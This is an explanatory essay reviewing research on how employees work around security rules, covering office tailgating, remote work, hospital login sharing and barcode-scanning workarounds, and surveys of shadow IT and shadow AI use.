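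Researchers have mostly asked employees what they would do. In *Productive Security*, Beautement, Becker and colleagues (2016) describe a way to do this on a large scale, with survey scenarios based on interviews so that the dilemmas resemble those employees face. At a large multinational, they found important differences between groups of employees, and the company used their work to set policy.

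One scenario in Kirlappos's thesis described people without visible visitor badges who waited near a barrier and occasionally tailgated into the main building. Of the 359 employees who answered, 57 per cent said they would confront them, ask for identification and take them back to reception. Another 4 per cent said they would confront them and then report their names, 34 per cent would notify security, and 5 per cent would assume that reception had checked them and carry on working.

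Interviews at the same company suggest much less vigilance. Only five of 30 employees said they would challenge a stranger in the office. Nine thought this unnecessary because somebody should have checked the person at the entrance, and three expected someone else to notice an outsider. The survey described suspicious behaviour and offered a short list of responses, most of them responsible, so its results probably overstate employees' alertness. Its questions were also about strangers, so they provide little evidence of whether the same employees hold the door for someone they recognise.

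If everyone inside relies on the check at the entrance, an intruder who gets past one polite employee may not be challenged again. One interviewee kept a work laptop in a locked desk drawer and sometimes left the key at home. The facilities staff opened the drawer straight away and never asked whether the desk was the interviewee's.

Propping a door open is in some ways worse than holding it for someone, because an employee holding a door sees who comes through, while one wedged open for a delivery or a cigarette break admits anyone until somebody closes it. Researchers have paid much less attention to propped doors than to passwords. One of the 118 interviewees mentioned that team talks covered doors left open, along with unlocked computers and papers on desks. This suggests that open doors were a familiar problem at the company, but it doesn't show how common they were or why people left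 them open.

### When people work away from the office

Remote workers have no office doors to deal with and fewer chances to pick up habits from people around them. For *Beyond the Office Walls*, Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) interviewed 20 people, 11 of whom worked entirely remotely and nine partly in an office. The researchers asked some questions indirectly, such as why someone might use a workaround, to make it easier for participants to admit to breaking rules.

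They concluded that each worker has a personal model of security, made up of their knowledge, beliefs, worries and habits. Previous jobs, past incidents and everyday online services shape this model. Workers compare it with their understanding of the employer's rules and tools, and their behaviour depends on how far the two overlap.

People comply with security policy when it mostly fits the demands of their job. One participant used only the company's computer for work because it was powerful enough to do everything the job required.

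Partial agreement leads to more varied behavior. A software developer used the company's VPN only occasionally because it was slow and seemed to be a way of monitoring staff. Other participants took precautions that no policy required, such as shredding documents at home. One participant shared files through Dropbox, which the employer prohibited. The company's own service had limitations, and the participant was reassured that Dropbox required a login.

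When the two have little in common, employees usually do what is convenient or productive. Company restrictions prevented one participant from printing certain work documents. The participant sent them to a personal email account and printed them from there, knowing this was risky.

The model helps describe why people diverge from official security, but it doesn't yet predict when they will. Alromaih and colleagues class one participant's use of Dropbox as partial agreement because the participant gave a security reason for it, and another's use of WeTransfer, also a file-sharing service, as poor agreement because the reason was convenience. Both participants sent files through a service their employer had ruled out, so the classification depends on the explanation, and people may prefer to give one that sounds responsible. The researchers also inferred the degree of agreement from the same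 interviews in which people described their behaviour. A stronger test would measure people's views of the rules first and then record what they do.

Isolation may encourage workarounds too. One participant said that colleagues were in theory always available on the company chat, but that people working alone try workarounds they wouldn't attempt in the office. Remote staff may not turn to official support either. In *Cybersecurity Challenge Analysis of Work-from-Anywhere (WFA)* (2024), a survey of remote staff, 67 per cent of those satisfied with their employer's IT support would contact it only occasionally, and all of the dissatisfied said they would never ask it for help. Some fixed problems themselves, while others asked colleagues or friends.

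But colleagues can also spread bad habits at a distance. Another interview participant began sharing work documents on WhatsApp, against company policy, because co-workers did. If isolation had a strong effect, people who never went to the office should have behaved differently from those who sometimes did. Alromaih and colleagues noticed no significant difference between the two groups, but the groups had only 11 and nine people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

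## How clinicians get past logins, timeouts and locks

Unlike remote staff, who usually work alone at a computer nobody else uses, hospital staff share computers, move between rooms all day and often have to drop one task to start another. A login designed for someone who sits down at one desk in the morning suits them badly. Koppel and colleagues, who found the supply-room code written on the door, describe workarounds at every stage of using a hospital computer and consider them normal practice in hospitals.

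### Logging in

Clinicians need passwords for several systems, each with its own rules and expiry date. Koppel and colleagues saw sticky notes with passwords on medical devices and in the rooms where staff prepare medicines. Some entire units shared a device password and taped it to the device. One software vendor gave out stickers for staff to write their username and password on and attach to the monitor.

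If a shared password is taped to a device, anyone standing next to it can log in, and the device can't record who in the unit used it. A personal password on a sticky note is worse in one respect, because anyone who reads it can act under its owner's name wherever that login works.

Password expiry causes particular trouble for people who rarely use a system. A physician who visits a hospital once a month may find that the password has expired since the last visit, and spend as long at the help desk as with patients. According to one medical informatics officer, expiry also makes hospital staff write their passwords down, as it does in offices. Koppel and colleagues also cite Heckle, who had earlier seen clinicians try to keep all their passwords the same, but the passwords soon stopped matching because they expired on different dates.

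Fingerprints don't necessarily solve the problem. A large city hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on every death certificate, but the fingerprint reader could recognise only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients. The rule was impossible for the other doctors to follow, rather than burdensome.

### Staying logged in

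Hospitals use timeouts, like the one in the physician's dictation system, to close a session when its user has left. A computer can't directly detect whether someone still needs the session, so it relies on a sign such as typing or a person's presence nearby. Both are misleading on a ward, where a doctor may step away to examine a patient and still need the chart a moment later.

At one hospital in the north-eastern United States, a sensor on top of each portable workstation logged doctors out when they moved away. The doctors put upside-down foam cups over the sensors, Koppel says in the University of Pennsylvania's *Penn Sociologist Tackles Electronic Health Records, Cybersecurity and Passwords*. At another hospital, the most junior member of a medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

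Pressing the space bar is probably safer than using a cup, because somebody has to stay near the computers to do it, and the timeouts start working again when that person leaves. A cup keeps the session open even after the doctor has gone home.

Sometimes a session stays open because of a rule that has nothing to do with security. Nurses at one hospital had to record, to the minute, when a patient entered the operating theatre, which was two minutes' walk from the computer. When records were on paper, they wrote the current time plus two minutes before setting off. The electronic record rejected future times, so the nurses stayed logged in, turned off the monitor, delivered the patient and came back to enter the time. Anyone who turned the monitor back on would have found the nurse's session open, though the dark screen might have deterred passers-by.

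### Logging out

Logging out takes a little effort, and it makes more work for the next person, who has to log in again. Heckle saw clinicians offer their open session to the next user as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. Refusing could seem both rude and slow.

In *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017) found similar pressure at a Dutch university hospital. They recorded about 200 hours of work by 47 doctors, nurses and clerks and identified 15 reasons for working around the records system. One was social norms, which included copying a colleague's method and doing what a fellow clinician asked or insisted on.

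Nurses who used computers on wheeled carts reserved their sessions without closing them by draping a sweater over the cart, leaving a large sign with their name, hiding the cart or lowering the laptop's screen. These are examples of shadow security, and they work only on people willing to respect them. At the same hospital, IT staff had added a keyboard shortcut for logging out to some computers but not others. Clinicians who tried it on a computer that lacked it stayed logged in without meaning to, so this was not a workaround.

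Forgetting to log out can also lock the user out. One hospital's records system allowed each person only one session at a time and did not clearly show where an existing session was open. A nurse called away from a cart without logging out might clean up and dress for surgery, then be unable to log in again. The nurse could take off the sterile gown and go back to the cart, or shout for a colleague outside the sterile area to stop work and close the session.

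Limiting each user to one session makes forgotten sessions harder to ignore, which may be why the hospital chose it. But the nurse discovers the forgotten session when she needs to log in elsewhere, where it is hard to close. She could get around the limit by borrowing a colleague's session, though Koppel and colleagues don't report whether any nurse did so.

### Having the right permissions

Clinicians who have logged in may still be unable to open a record or enter an order. Hospitals limit permissions so that staff see only what their job requires, but clinicians' jobs change often. Residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, move to a new service every 30 days. If a resident's access covers only the current service, somebody has to change it every month, and the resident can no longer open a former patient's record when a colleague asks for advice. An infectious-disease specialist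 who sits on a committee for medication errors also needs pharmacy and nursing records. Koppel and colleagues report that nurses in some hospitals log in sometimes as nurses and sometimes as doctors.

A doctor with the right permissions may not be near a computer. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, studied the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital through 17 interviews and observation of six staff. One physician described taking a nurse's call in a corridor, approving a medicine verbally and entering the order later. This is safer than giving the nurse a password, because the nurse gains no lasting access and the order carries the right doctor's name. But if the doctor forgets to enter it, the record will show that the patient never received the medicine.

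Hospitals have good reasons to limit how many people can open a record. In 2019, the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga Hospital in The Hague €460,000 after more than 80 employees got into the file of a well-known patient. Boonstra and colleagues call this a workaround, though it resembles the snooping in the Arizona congresswoman's records.

Trainees may learn on the wards that limits on opening patient records are flexible. *Erosion of Digital Professionalism During Medical Students' Core Clinical Clerkships* surveyed about 50 medical students before and after their main clinical placements. The share who thought it unprofessional to open the record of a patient outside their care without being told to fell from 98 to 71 per cent. Thirty-two per cent had done it themselves, and all of them had seen someone else do it.

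### How many clinicians use each other's logins

Kraushaar and Bohnet-Joschko (2025) point out in *The Role of the Organization in Promoting Information Security–Related Behavior* that there is little empirical research on security behaviour in hospitals. The most direct figures on credential sharing come from *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, an anonymous online survey by Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017). They sent it to healthcare staff they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for medical personnel. Of the 299 respondents, 220 (73.6 per cent) said another staff member had given them a login at least once. The 171 who said how many had received an average of 4.75 logins each.

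All 45 residents had received someone else's login, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses (58 per cent). Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses' duties are easier to define in advance, so their permissions fit their work better. A nurse can also pass a task outside those duties to a doctor, but a junior doctor on call may have nobody to pass it to.

Medical students and interns often said they had been given someone else's login because they had no account or their permissions were too narrow. Seventy-seven per cent of students said they needed the system but had no account, compared with 28 per cent of working staff. Among interns, 83 per cent gave this reason and 69 per cent said their permissions were too narrow. Among nurses, the figures were 10 and 15 per cent. In Israel, where the researchers worked, medical students could change departments every week, but registering for an account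 was strict and slow. The new office worker who waited four months for access had the same problem.

The survey's headline figure is much less certain than it looks. About 2,500 people saw the invitation, and roughly seven out of eight did not respond. If none of them had ever received someone else's login, the true share would be 220 out of 2,500, or about 9 per cent. People who had shared logins may have been more interested in the subject and so more likely to answer. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior physician might have been recalling a single incident as an intern. The question was about receiving logins, so the answers don't show how many people gave theirs away, and a few colleagues could have supplied many trainees.

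A Spanish survey found a similar pattern among students. Beltran-Aroca, Ruiz-Montero and colleagues (2021), in *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality*, analysed 245 replies from final-year medical students, chosen to reflect the size of each university. Of these students, 59.2 per cent had opened electronic patient records with a login supplied by a healthcare professional. Only 6.7 per cent of the student population had completed the questionnaire, so here too the students who chose to answer may not be typical.

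Interviews at the Dutch hospital seem to contradict these surveys. Most of the staff Boonstra and colleagues interviewed denied sharing logins, and no physician admitted it, but five support staff said it happened. One physician imagined it happening when a busy doctor on the phone tells a colleague to just fix the problem. Boonstra and colleagues attribute the practice to nurses and support staff in one passage, but later report that support staff had seen physicians do it.

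The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Hassidim and colleagues deliberately asked whether anyone had shared a login *with* the respondent, which is easier to admit than sharing one's own. Their respondents were anonymous, while the Dutch physicians had to admit sharing to an interviewer. Support staff had less to lose by describing what other people did. But the Dutch interviews covered one department with a fairly new records system, and sharing may have been rarer there than in the careers of Israeli residents.

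In *Latent Profiles of Self-Reported Patient Privacy Protection Practices Among Hospital Healthcare Workers*, Lee (2026) analysed answers from 213 staff at one South Korean hospital. The least careful sixth scored an average of 3.08 out of 5 for not sharing logins, close to the neutral midpoint. Occupation did not predict who belonged to this group. However, Lee formed the groups from 11 privacy habits combined, and only 20 respondents were physicians, so the study could easily have missed a difference in login sharing between professions.

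### Barcodes on patients and medicines

A login checks a staff member's identity. Many hospitals also have nurses scan barcodes on the medicine's package and the patient's wristband, and the system alerts the nurse if either doesn't match the doctor's order. Barcode scanning protects patients rather than data, so it isn't strictly a security control. But it is a routine precaution, and researchers have much better data on how often staff skip it than on login sharing.

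Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings, helped one hospital analyse what could go wrong, and examined computer logs. They found 15 types of workaround:

- Seven left out a step, such as scanning the wristband or checking the label by eye.
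- One changed the order, with staff recording a dose before the patient had taken it.
- Seven altered a step or added an unauthorised one, such as scanning a copy of the patient's barcode instead of the wristband.

Staff kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, door frames and clipboards, or wore several around a sleeve. In an example from the University of Pennsylvania article, a patient's medicine was in a refrigerator down another corridor and up and down stairs. Staff took a copy of the patient's barcode there instead of moving the patient, and carried copies for several patients at once. The scanner could then confirm that a medicine matched a barcode, but not that the right patient would receive it.

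The researchers identified 31 probable causes, grouped under technology, tasks, organisation, patients and surroundings. Some made scanning impossible, such as a wristband a patient had chewed or soaked. On some packages, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Other causes made scanning burdensome, such as a cart too big to fit into the patient's room. Sometimes nurses were trying to avoid disturbing the patient, for example by muting the system's alarms or by not waking someone to reach a wristband. Most workarounds had several causes, and the failure to scan a medicine had 19, so fixing one cause would often leave others in place.

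The system let staff record a medicine without a confirming scan if they gave a reason. In December 2005, staff at four of the hospitals used this override for 10.3 per cent of medicines (31,772 of 307,698) and 4.2 per cent of patient checks. In more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, staff said only that the barcode would not scan. Just 35 were classed as cases where scanning was slower or harder than another method. A nurse who skipped a scan to save time would have had good reason to say that the barcode would not scan.

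The override rate is therefore a poor measure of workarounds. It includes cases where a nurse had no alternative, and it misses copied wristbands, which produce a successful scan. Direct observation in Dutch hospitals gave a much higher figure. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports at least one workaround in 66 per cent of 5,793 administrations. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports 62.7 per cent, also from 5,793 administrations, and found that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the evening round as in the morning.

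After adjusting for other factors, Van der Veen and colleagues also found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when staff used a workaround. This doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, because a missing medicine or a chaotic shift could lead to both. Seventy-eight per cent of the errors were omissions, and only 8 per cent involved medicines that nobody had ordered.

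Some evidence suggests that scanning prevents the more dangerous mistakes. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* found errors in 13.0 per cent of scanned medicines and 19.5 per cent of unscanned ones, and all the potentially harmful errors involved unscanned medicines. However, medicines that are awkward to scan may also be harder to give correctly.

Over a year at the four American hospitals, Koppel and colleagues counted 23,828 alerts that apparently led staff to change what they were doing. Each was a possible mistake, but there were fewer than four for every 1,000 checks, so a nurse who skips a scan will almost always find that nothing goes wrong.

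Many of the same obstacles remain. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes unreliable wristband printers, laptop carts that other staff had taken for other tasks, and labels made unreadable by the liquid medicines they were on. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* found similar problems in earlier interview and observation studies. In *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit*, Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau (2025) reported scanning compliance of only 58, 33 and 50 per cent in the first three months of 2024.

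### Wrong patients, false records and delayed care

An open session can lead a doctor to treat the wrong patient. Koppel and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians ordered medicines without realising that the screen still showed somebody else's chart. But logging out would not prevent every such mistake. One senior resident clicked on the wrong one of two patients named Malone and ordered a potentially lethal dose of a diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose water. The patient escaped serious harm only because they had drunk enough that morning. None of these studies establishes what share of orders for the wrong patient result from open sessions.

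Some workarounds put false information into the record. One system required clinicians to order a blood thinner for any patient who met certain criteria before they could log out, even if the patient was already taking one. Clinicians ordered a second dose, logged out, then logged back in to cancel it. The second dose could have killed a patient who received it before the clinician cancelled the order.

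Smaller falsehoods may be more common because they seem harmless. A nurse at the Dutch hospital emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm but recorded the time as 9:59 pm because the system closed the day at 10 pm, and the nurse considered the difference negligible. A physician there made up answers to get past a warning that blocked a prescription, and thought that doing so could create a false sense of safety. Blijleven and colleagues also found that staff worked around required fields when neither they nor the patient had the information. Requiring an answer in every field therefore does not ensure that the record is accurate.

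When clinicians share logins, the audit trail, the system's record of who did what, shows the wrong person. A hospital technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports on patients, which would have appeared to be the physician's work. Logins lent in good faith can also cause problems. If a nurse orders a medicine under a doctor's name, a colleague with a question about the dose may call the doctor, who knows nothing about the order. One support worker at the Dutch hospital feared that someone without enough knowledge might order a drug to which the patient was allergic. Shared logins also make it harder to catch employees who look through records out of curiosity, since they can say someone else was using the account.

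Clinicians weigh these harms against the danger of making a patient wait. Koppel and colleagues present this choice in their title, which asks whether the reader wants "My Password or a Dead Patient". Yet they don't report a death caused by a login, and they didn't measure how long security steps delayed treatment. The lack of reported deaths isn't strong evidence that delays are harmless, because when a workaround gets treatment to a patient in time, there is no injury to report.

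Workarounds can also cause delay. A doctor who couldn't find a drug in the hospital's list typed the order into a text box, expecting colleagues to see it. They couldn't see the box, so nobody acted on the order, and the patient lost half their stomach.

The risk to the patient is a good reason to borrow a login in an emergency, when a minute may matter and the borrower can explain the entry afterwards. It is a weaker reason for routine sharing. The students and interns in the Israeli survey mostly needed logins because the hospital had not given them accounts or suitable permissions, and a hospital knows in advance when new trainees will arrive. But if it has not prepared for them, refusing to share a login still leaves the trainee unable to work and the patient waiting.

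### Whether security competes with care

Carboni, Brightwell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine*, argue that hospitals should stop treating security and care as opposing aims. They object to the common practice of calling users the weakest link. In their view, clinicians who break a rule have often made an informed decision based on different values, so repeating the rule won't help. Staff must share information to care for patients, and a security policy that ignores this will fail. Hospitals should therefore study how clinicians already protect information and develop the rules with them.

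Research by Hedström and colleagues at two small Swedish hospitals included interviews with 24 clinicians. Staff stuck passwords above their computers and wrote one on the wall of a consultation room. They also left the patient registration system open for everyone to use. But they protected medical records much more carefully. One counsellor sometimes left especially sensitive details out of the record, because patients had shared them in confidence and many other staff could read the record.

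Clinicians elsewhere have also broken rules to protect privacy. At a hospital that monitored intensive-care patients by camera from a distant nursing station, nurses covered the camera while bathing a patient to preserve the patient's dignity. This interrupted monitoring meant to keep the patient safe, but the risk was probably small because a nurse was at the bedside.

Confidentiality can affect a patient's health as well as their dignity. Beltran-Aroca and colleagues note that people who don't expect privacy may withhold important information or avoid seeking care. A clinician who lends a login to speed up one patient's treatment may therefore weaken a protection that other patients depend on. Those patients' interests are easier to overlook because they aren't in the room.

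The Swedish example supports the claim that staff think about privacy, but it doesn't show that they judge every risk well. Carboni and colleagues chose it from published research to illustrate the tension they wanted to discuss. The staff regarded the clinic's list of expected patients as less sensitive than the medical records, yet at some clinics a name on that list would suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians are also better placed to judge which facts would embarrass a patient than what an intruder could do with a password posted on the wall.

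Even a clinician who judges carefully can face a conflict between protecting a patient's privacy and keeping that patient safe. When the counsellor leaves a disclosure out of the record, curious colleagues can't read it, but neither can a doctor who might need it to choose a safe treatment. Emergency access and faster logins can reduce the time clinicians lose to security, but the counsellor would still have to decide what to write down.

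## Unapproved tools, from cloud accounts to AI assistants

Clinicians who borrow a login or cover a sensor are still using the hospital's own computer system, but other staff work outside it entirely. Doctors at one large hospital tried Google Hangouts, a consumer messaging service, to consult each other. An IT assessment uncovered the arrangement, and the hospital replaced it. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) describes this case and 26 other systems that staff built or bought without approval.

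The doctors' messaging service was shadow IT. Shadow AI is shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI system, such as a chatbot that an employee uses for work through a personal account. Neither is necessarily a workaround, because people can only work around controls they know about. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies, cites research in which 80 per cent of the employees who violated IT standards did not know it.

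### How a shadow system starts and spreads

Shadow systems usually start when official systems don't provide something staff need. For example, a remote unit of a telecoms company had to wait several days for central support, so it improvised its own internet telephone service. Of the studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 41 per cent cited shortcomings in the official systems as a cause, 41 per cent cited a poor fit between the IT department and the departments it serves, and 21 per cent cited slow responses from IT.

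Staff also need access to a tool. Web services and smartphones let employees get software without technical help, and renting a service costs little at first. Easier access to technology appeared as a cause in 21 per cent of the studies, and the hope of saving money in 19 per cent. These are percentages of studies, not of shadow systems, so they partly reflect what researchers chose to examine. Twenty-two of the 107 studies collected no data of their own.

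If an unapproved tool works, colleagues adopt it, much as office staff taught each other to get attachments past an email filter. At one firm, experienced users in one department secretly ran a file-sharing service in the company's data centre, and other employees heard about it by word of mouth. A room-booking tool began in one unit that had trouble with reservations. In-house consultants then made it more robust, and many other units now use it.

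AI may speed up this process. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer as well as answering questions, make it almost free to build a new tool. The agents also leave behind scripts and automations that nobody approved. In the paper's model, shadow IT grows exponentially once these multiply faster than the organisation retires them.

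Suppose a company has 100 unapproved scripts. Each month, employees create ten new scripts for every 100 that exist, and the IT department retires five of every 100. The total then grows by 5 per cent a month and doubles in about 14 months. If the department retired more than ten in every 100, the total would shrink. These numbers are invented, and Canale and Soulis stress that their model does not measure how fast shadow IT is growing.

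### What happens after discovery

Organisations often discover shadow systems by accident. An IT service provider came across a whole suite of unapproved monitoring tools while it was installing Windows 7. Other systems come to light when a company reorganises, or when the system itself breaks down and its users have to ask for help. The 27 systems then met four different fates:

| Outcome | Number of systems | Example |
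|---|---|---|
| Removed without a replacement | 4 | GPS computers in a waste company's trucks |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | The doctors' messaging service |
| Kept, with the IT department taking over | 4 | The room-booking tool |
| Kept, with the original department still in charge | 8 | A program that simulates natural disasters for an insurer |

The systems that organisations removed or replaced usually had technical faults and depended on too few people. The waste company's truck computers ran on a platform that quickly went out of date, and the software supplier went bankrupt. But six of the eight most widely used systems survived, probably because so many people and other programs relied on them. A shadow system that spreads quickly may therefore be hard to remove by the time anyone in authority finds it.

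The IT department and the staff who ran the system trusted each other in only four of the 27 cases. All four systems were replaced, but the staff could help with the change. One employee who had built an unauthorised planning database helped create its successor and contributed knowledge that the IT department lacked.

The 27 cases don't show how often each outcome occurs, because interviewees in Germany and Switzerland picked systems they considered revealing. Most cases rest on one person's account, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, Fürstenau and colleagues classify a tool for forecasting equipment needs as staying with its department, but they also report that a more advanced central system replaced it.

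The study also can't include systems that nobody has found. In their 2019 review, Klotz and colleagues repeated a claim from a trade magazine article that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT, but did not test it. The claim may well be true, but Canale and Soulis cite it as the review's own conclusion, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Teachers, lecturers and their apps

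In business, IT departments generally try to stop shadow IT. Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* that American schools and universities are often more relaxed. In late 2024 they surveyed 375 educators, 251 from schools and 124 from higher education, and then 21 administrators, nearly all from higher education. They defined shadow IT as any tool that instructors acquired themselves rather than one their institution provided.

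The educators named 494 different apps, including the quiz program Kahoot!, ChatGPT and Google Classroom. They heard about these apps most often from colleagues, and next most often from administrators and supervisors. Seven of the 21 administrators said they had recommended such tools, sometimes because the official platforms couldn't meet a specialised need. The definition therefore covers some tools that a manager had informally approved.

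Only 80 of the school educators and 30 of those in higher education knew of an institutional policy on shadow IT. Of these 110 people, 22 admitted breaking it. One complained that the institution offered no "workable path" to new technologies. Another said that staff were not supposed to use unapproved applications, but that "many, like myself, ignore the rule".

The other 88 had also used tools they acquired themselves, because only people who had done so could take the survey. Some of their institutions may have allowed it, as 13 of the administrators said they decided case by case and only three reported a clear ban. The 265 educators who knew of no policy could not have knowingly broken one, so most of the shadow IT in this survey was probably not a workaround in the strict sense.

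The survey excluded educators who had never used shadow IT, so it can't show what share of educators use it. It also asked each participant to list at least three apps, which raised the total. Some answers may be unreliable, since three educators listed Edmodo, a classroom platform, and only one said they had stopped using it, even though the company had shut down in 2022.

Most educators meant well but did not check the tools carefully. They scored highly on a questionnaire about valuing other people's privacy, but only 24 explicitly mentioned security or privacy as a reason for choosing an app. All 62 who distrusted one of their apps kept using it, because it was embedded in their work or they saw no suitable alternative. Ten also had their students register with it.

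Abandoning an app doesn't remove the data it has collected. Ninety-four educators had stopped using at least one of their apps, but only 13 knew of a way to delete the data, and nine of them had used it. At one institution, staff created another danger by automatically forwarding their work email to personal accounts, where the security team could no longer detect phishing messages or tell when somebody had fallen for one.

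### Why surveys of shadow AI disagree

In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned employers about shadow AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the agency cited Microsoft research in which 71 per cent of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, so the agency's warning is not independent evidence for it.

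Other recent surveys give much lower figures. BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, put the share at 49 per cent. Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* puts it at up to one-third, and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the full range from the same research, one-fifth to one-third.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result | What the sponsor sells |
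|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | People who have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% | AI tools for workplaces |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with more than 500 staff, November 2025 | People who use AI tools their employer has not sanctioned | 49% | Protection against data theft |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, December 2025 and January 2026 | People who use AI outside the IT department's influence and governance | 20–33% | Managed devices and security services |

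Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Microsoft's 71 per cent includes anyone who has used an unapproved tool at work even once. Microsoft also reports that 51 per cent do so every week, which is close to BlackFog's figure, but it is unclear whether this is 51 per cent of all employees or of those who had ever used such tools. If the latter, weekly users are only about 36 per cent of employees (0.51 × 0.71).

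The surveys also define "unapproved" differently. BlackFog reports separately that 34 per cent of respondents used free versions of AI tools their company had approved. Someone who pastes a contract into a personal account on an approved chatbot might say yes if asked about consumer tools but no if asked about unsanctioned tools.

Lenovo's category is even harder for employees to judge, since few know exactly what the IT department oversees. The range is also odd, because a survey question normally produces a single percentage. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that 22 per cent of AI users in the survey said their employer provided no AI tools, and 31 per cent said it provided no training. These figures are close to the ends of the range, so Lenovo may have inferred it from such answers rather than asking about oversight directly.

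Employer size may also matter. The reported share falls as the minimum employer size rises, from no stated minimum in Microsoft's survey to 500 staff in BlackFog's and 1,000 in Lenovo's. Large organisations may be more likely to supply an approved tool. But the countries and questions also differed, so the three results can't isolate the effect of size.

All three sponsors benefit if shadow AI looks common and dangerous, so their commercial interests don't explain why the figures differ, but they do affect how the companies present the results. Lenovo claims in its headline that 70 per cent of workplace AI is uncontrolled, but the text beneath it gives 70 per cent as the share of employees who use AI every week. The release then advertises Lenovo's managed security service.

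Other figures that seem comparable often have a different base. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78 per cent of AI users brought their own tools to work. Since 75 per cent of the knowledge workers surveyed used AI at work, about 58 per cent of all those surveyed brought their own tools. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* cites a Nuffield Trust survey in which 28 per cent of British family doctors used AI in their practice and 11 per cent used public tools. Some of those public tools may have been approved by the practice.

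A 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, also cited by Canale and Soulis, asked instead about breaking rules. Forty-four per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. That figure could include people who entered confidential data into an approved tool, and could leave out people whose employer had no policy. Sixty-one per cent also said they had avoided revealing their use of AI, so even the higher figures could be too low.

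These surveys support the claim that shadow AI is common, including at large companies. The 71 per cent figure is best read as the share of UK employees who have ever tried it. None of the surveys checked the answers against usage records.

### Senior bankers and private messages

Senior staff may be more willing than their juniors to use unapproved tools. In BlackFog's survey, 69 per cent of presidents and top executives believed that speed outweighed privacy or security, compared with 37 per cent of administrative staff. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by the news site Cybernews in which 59 per cent of US employees and 93 per cent of executives and senior managers used shadow AI.

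The best-documented case involving senior staff predates the spread of AI assistants. US rules require financial firms to keep records of business communications so that regulators can check what bankers told clients and each other. Messages on a banker's private phone usually don't reach the firm's archive.

In September 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, announced that 16 Wall Street firms had agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in penalties. The firms admitted that their employees had routinely discussed business through messaging apps on personal devices between January 2018 and September 2021. The firms had failed to keep most of these messages. The SEC found the practice at all 16 firms and at several levels of authority, including supervisors and senior executives. On the same day, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which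 regulates derivatives, announced penalties of more than $710 million against 11 financial institutions for similar failures.

The SEC had already fined JPMorgan's securities business $125 million in December 2021. The firm admitted that the practice was widespread and that staff did not hide it internally. Managing directors and other senior supervisors, who were responsible for enforcing the policy, used their personal devices in the same way.

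These cases rest on admissions and on messages that investigators recovered, so they are stronger evidence than a survey would be that the conduct took place. They are weaker evidence of motive. A banker might reply on WhatsApp because a client who writes there probably expects an answer there, and asking the client to switch to email could seem unhelpful. That would be a workaround. But a banker might equally prefer a channel that leaves no record, which could be an attempt to escape scrutiny that has little to do with getting work done.

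### Burden or convenience?

A person may use an unapproved tool because the employer offers nothing suitable, the approved tool is slow or inadequate, or they like another one better. In Microsoft's survey, 41 per cent said they used consumer AI because they were used to it in their personal life, while 28 per cent said their company did not provide an approved option.

Kelso and colleagues found a similar mixture among educators. They report that 117 people chose their own apps even though their institution offered an alternative, mostly because they knew the app better, found it easier to use, or thought the official one was outdated. However, their table of reasons appears to divide the same 117 into 84 who lacked an institutional tool and 33 who had used the app for a long time, so it is unclear how many had an adequate alternative.

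Studies of ordinary shadow IT also conflict. Many researchers attribute it to poor official systems, but Klotz and colleagues cite an experiment by Haag and colleagues that suggests otherwise. Participants who used a shadow system rated the mandatory system no less useful than other participants did. If its faults had driven them away, they should have rated it lower. Haag and colleagues concluded that improving the mandatory system would probably not stop people from using shadow systems.

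Familiarity partly overlaps with burden. A teacher who has built three years of quizzes in one app would have to rebuild them in another, and the time this takes is part of the burden of complying. But that burden arises from the teacher's earlier choice, and it falls once the quizzes are moved. By contrast, a teacher whose institution offers no quiz program faces the same obstacle every week.

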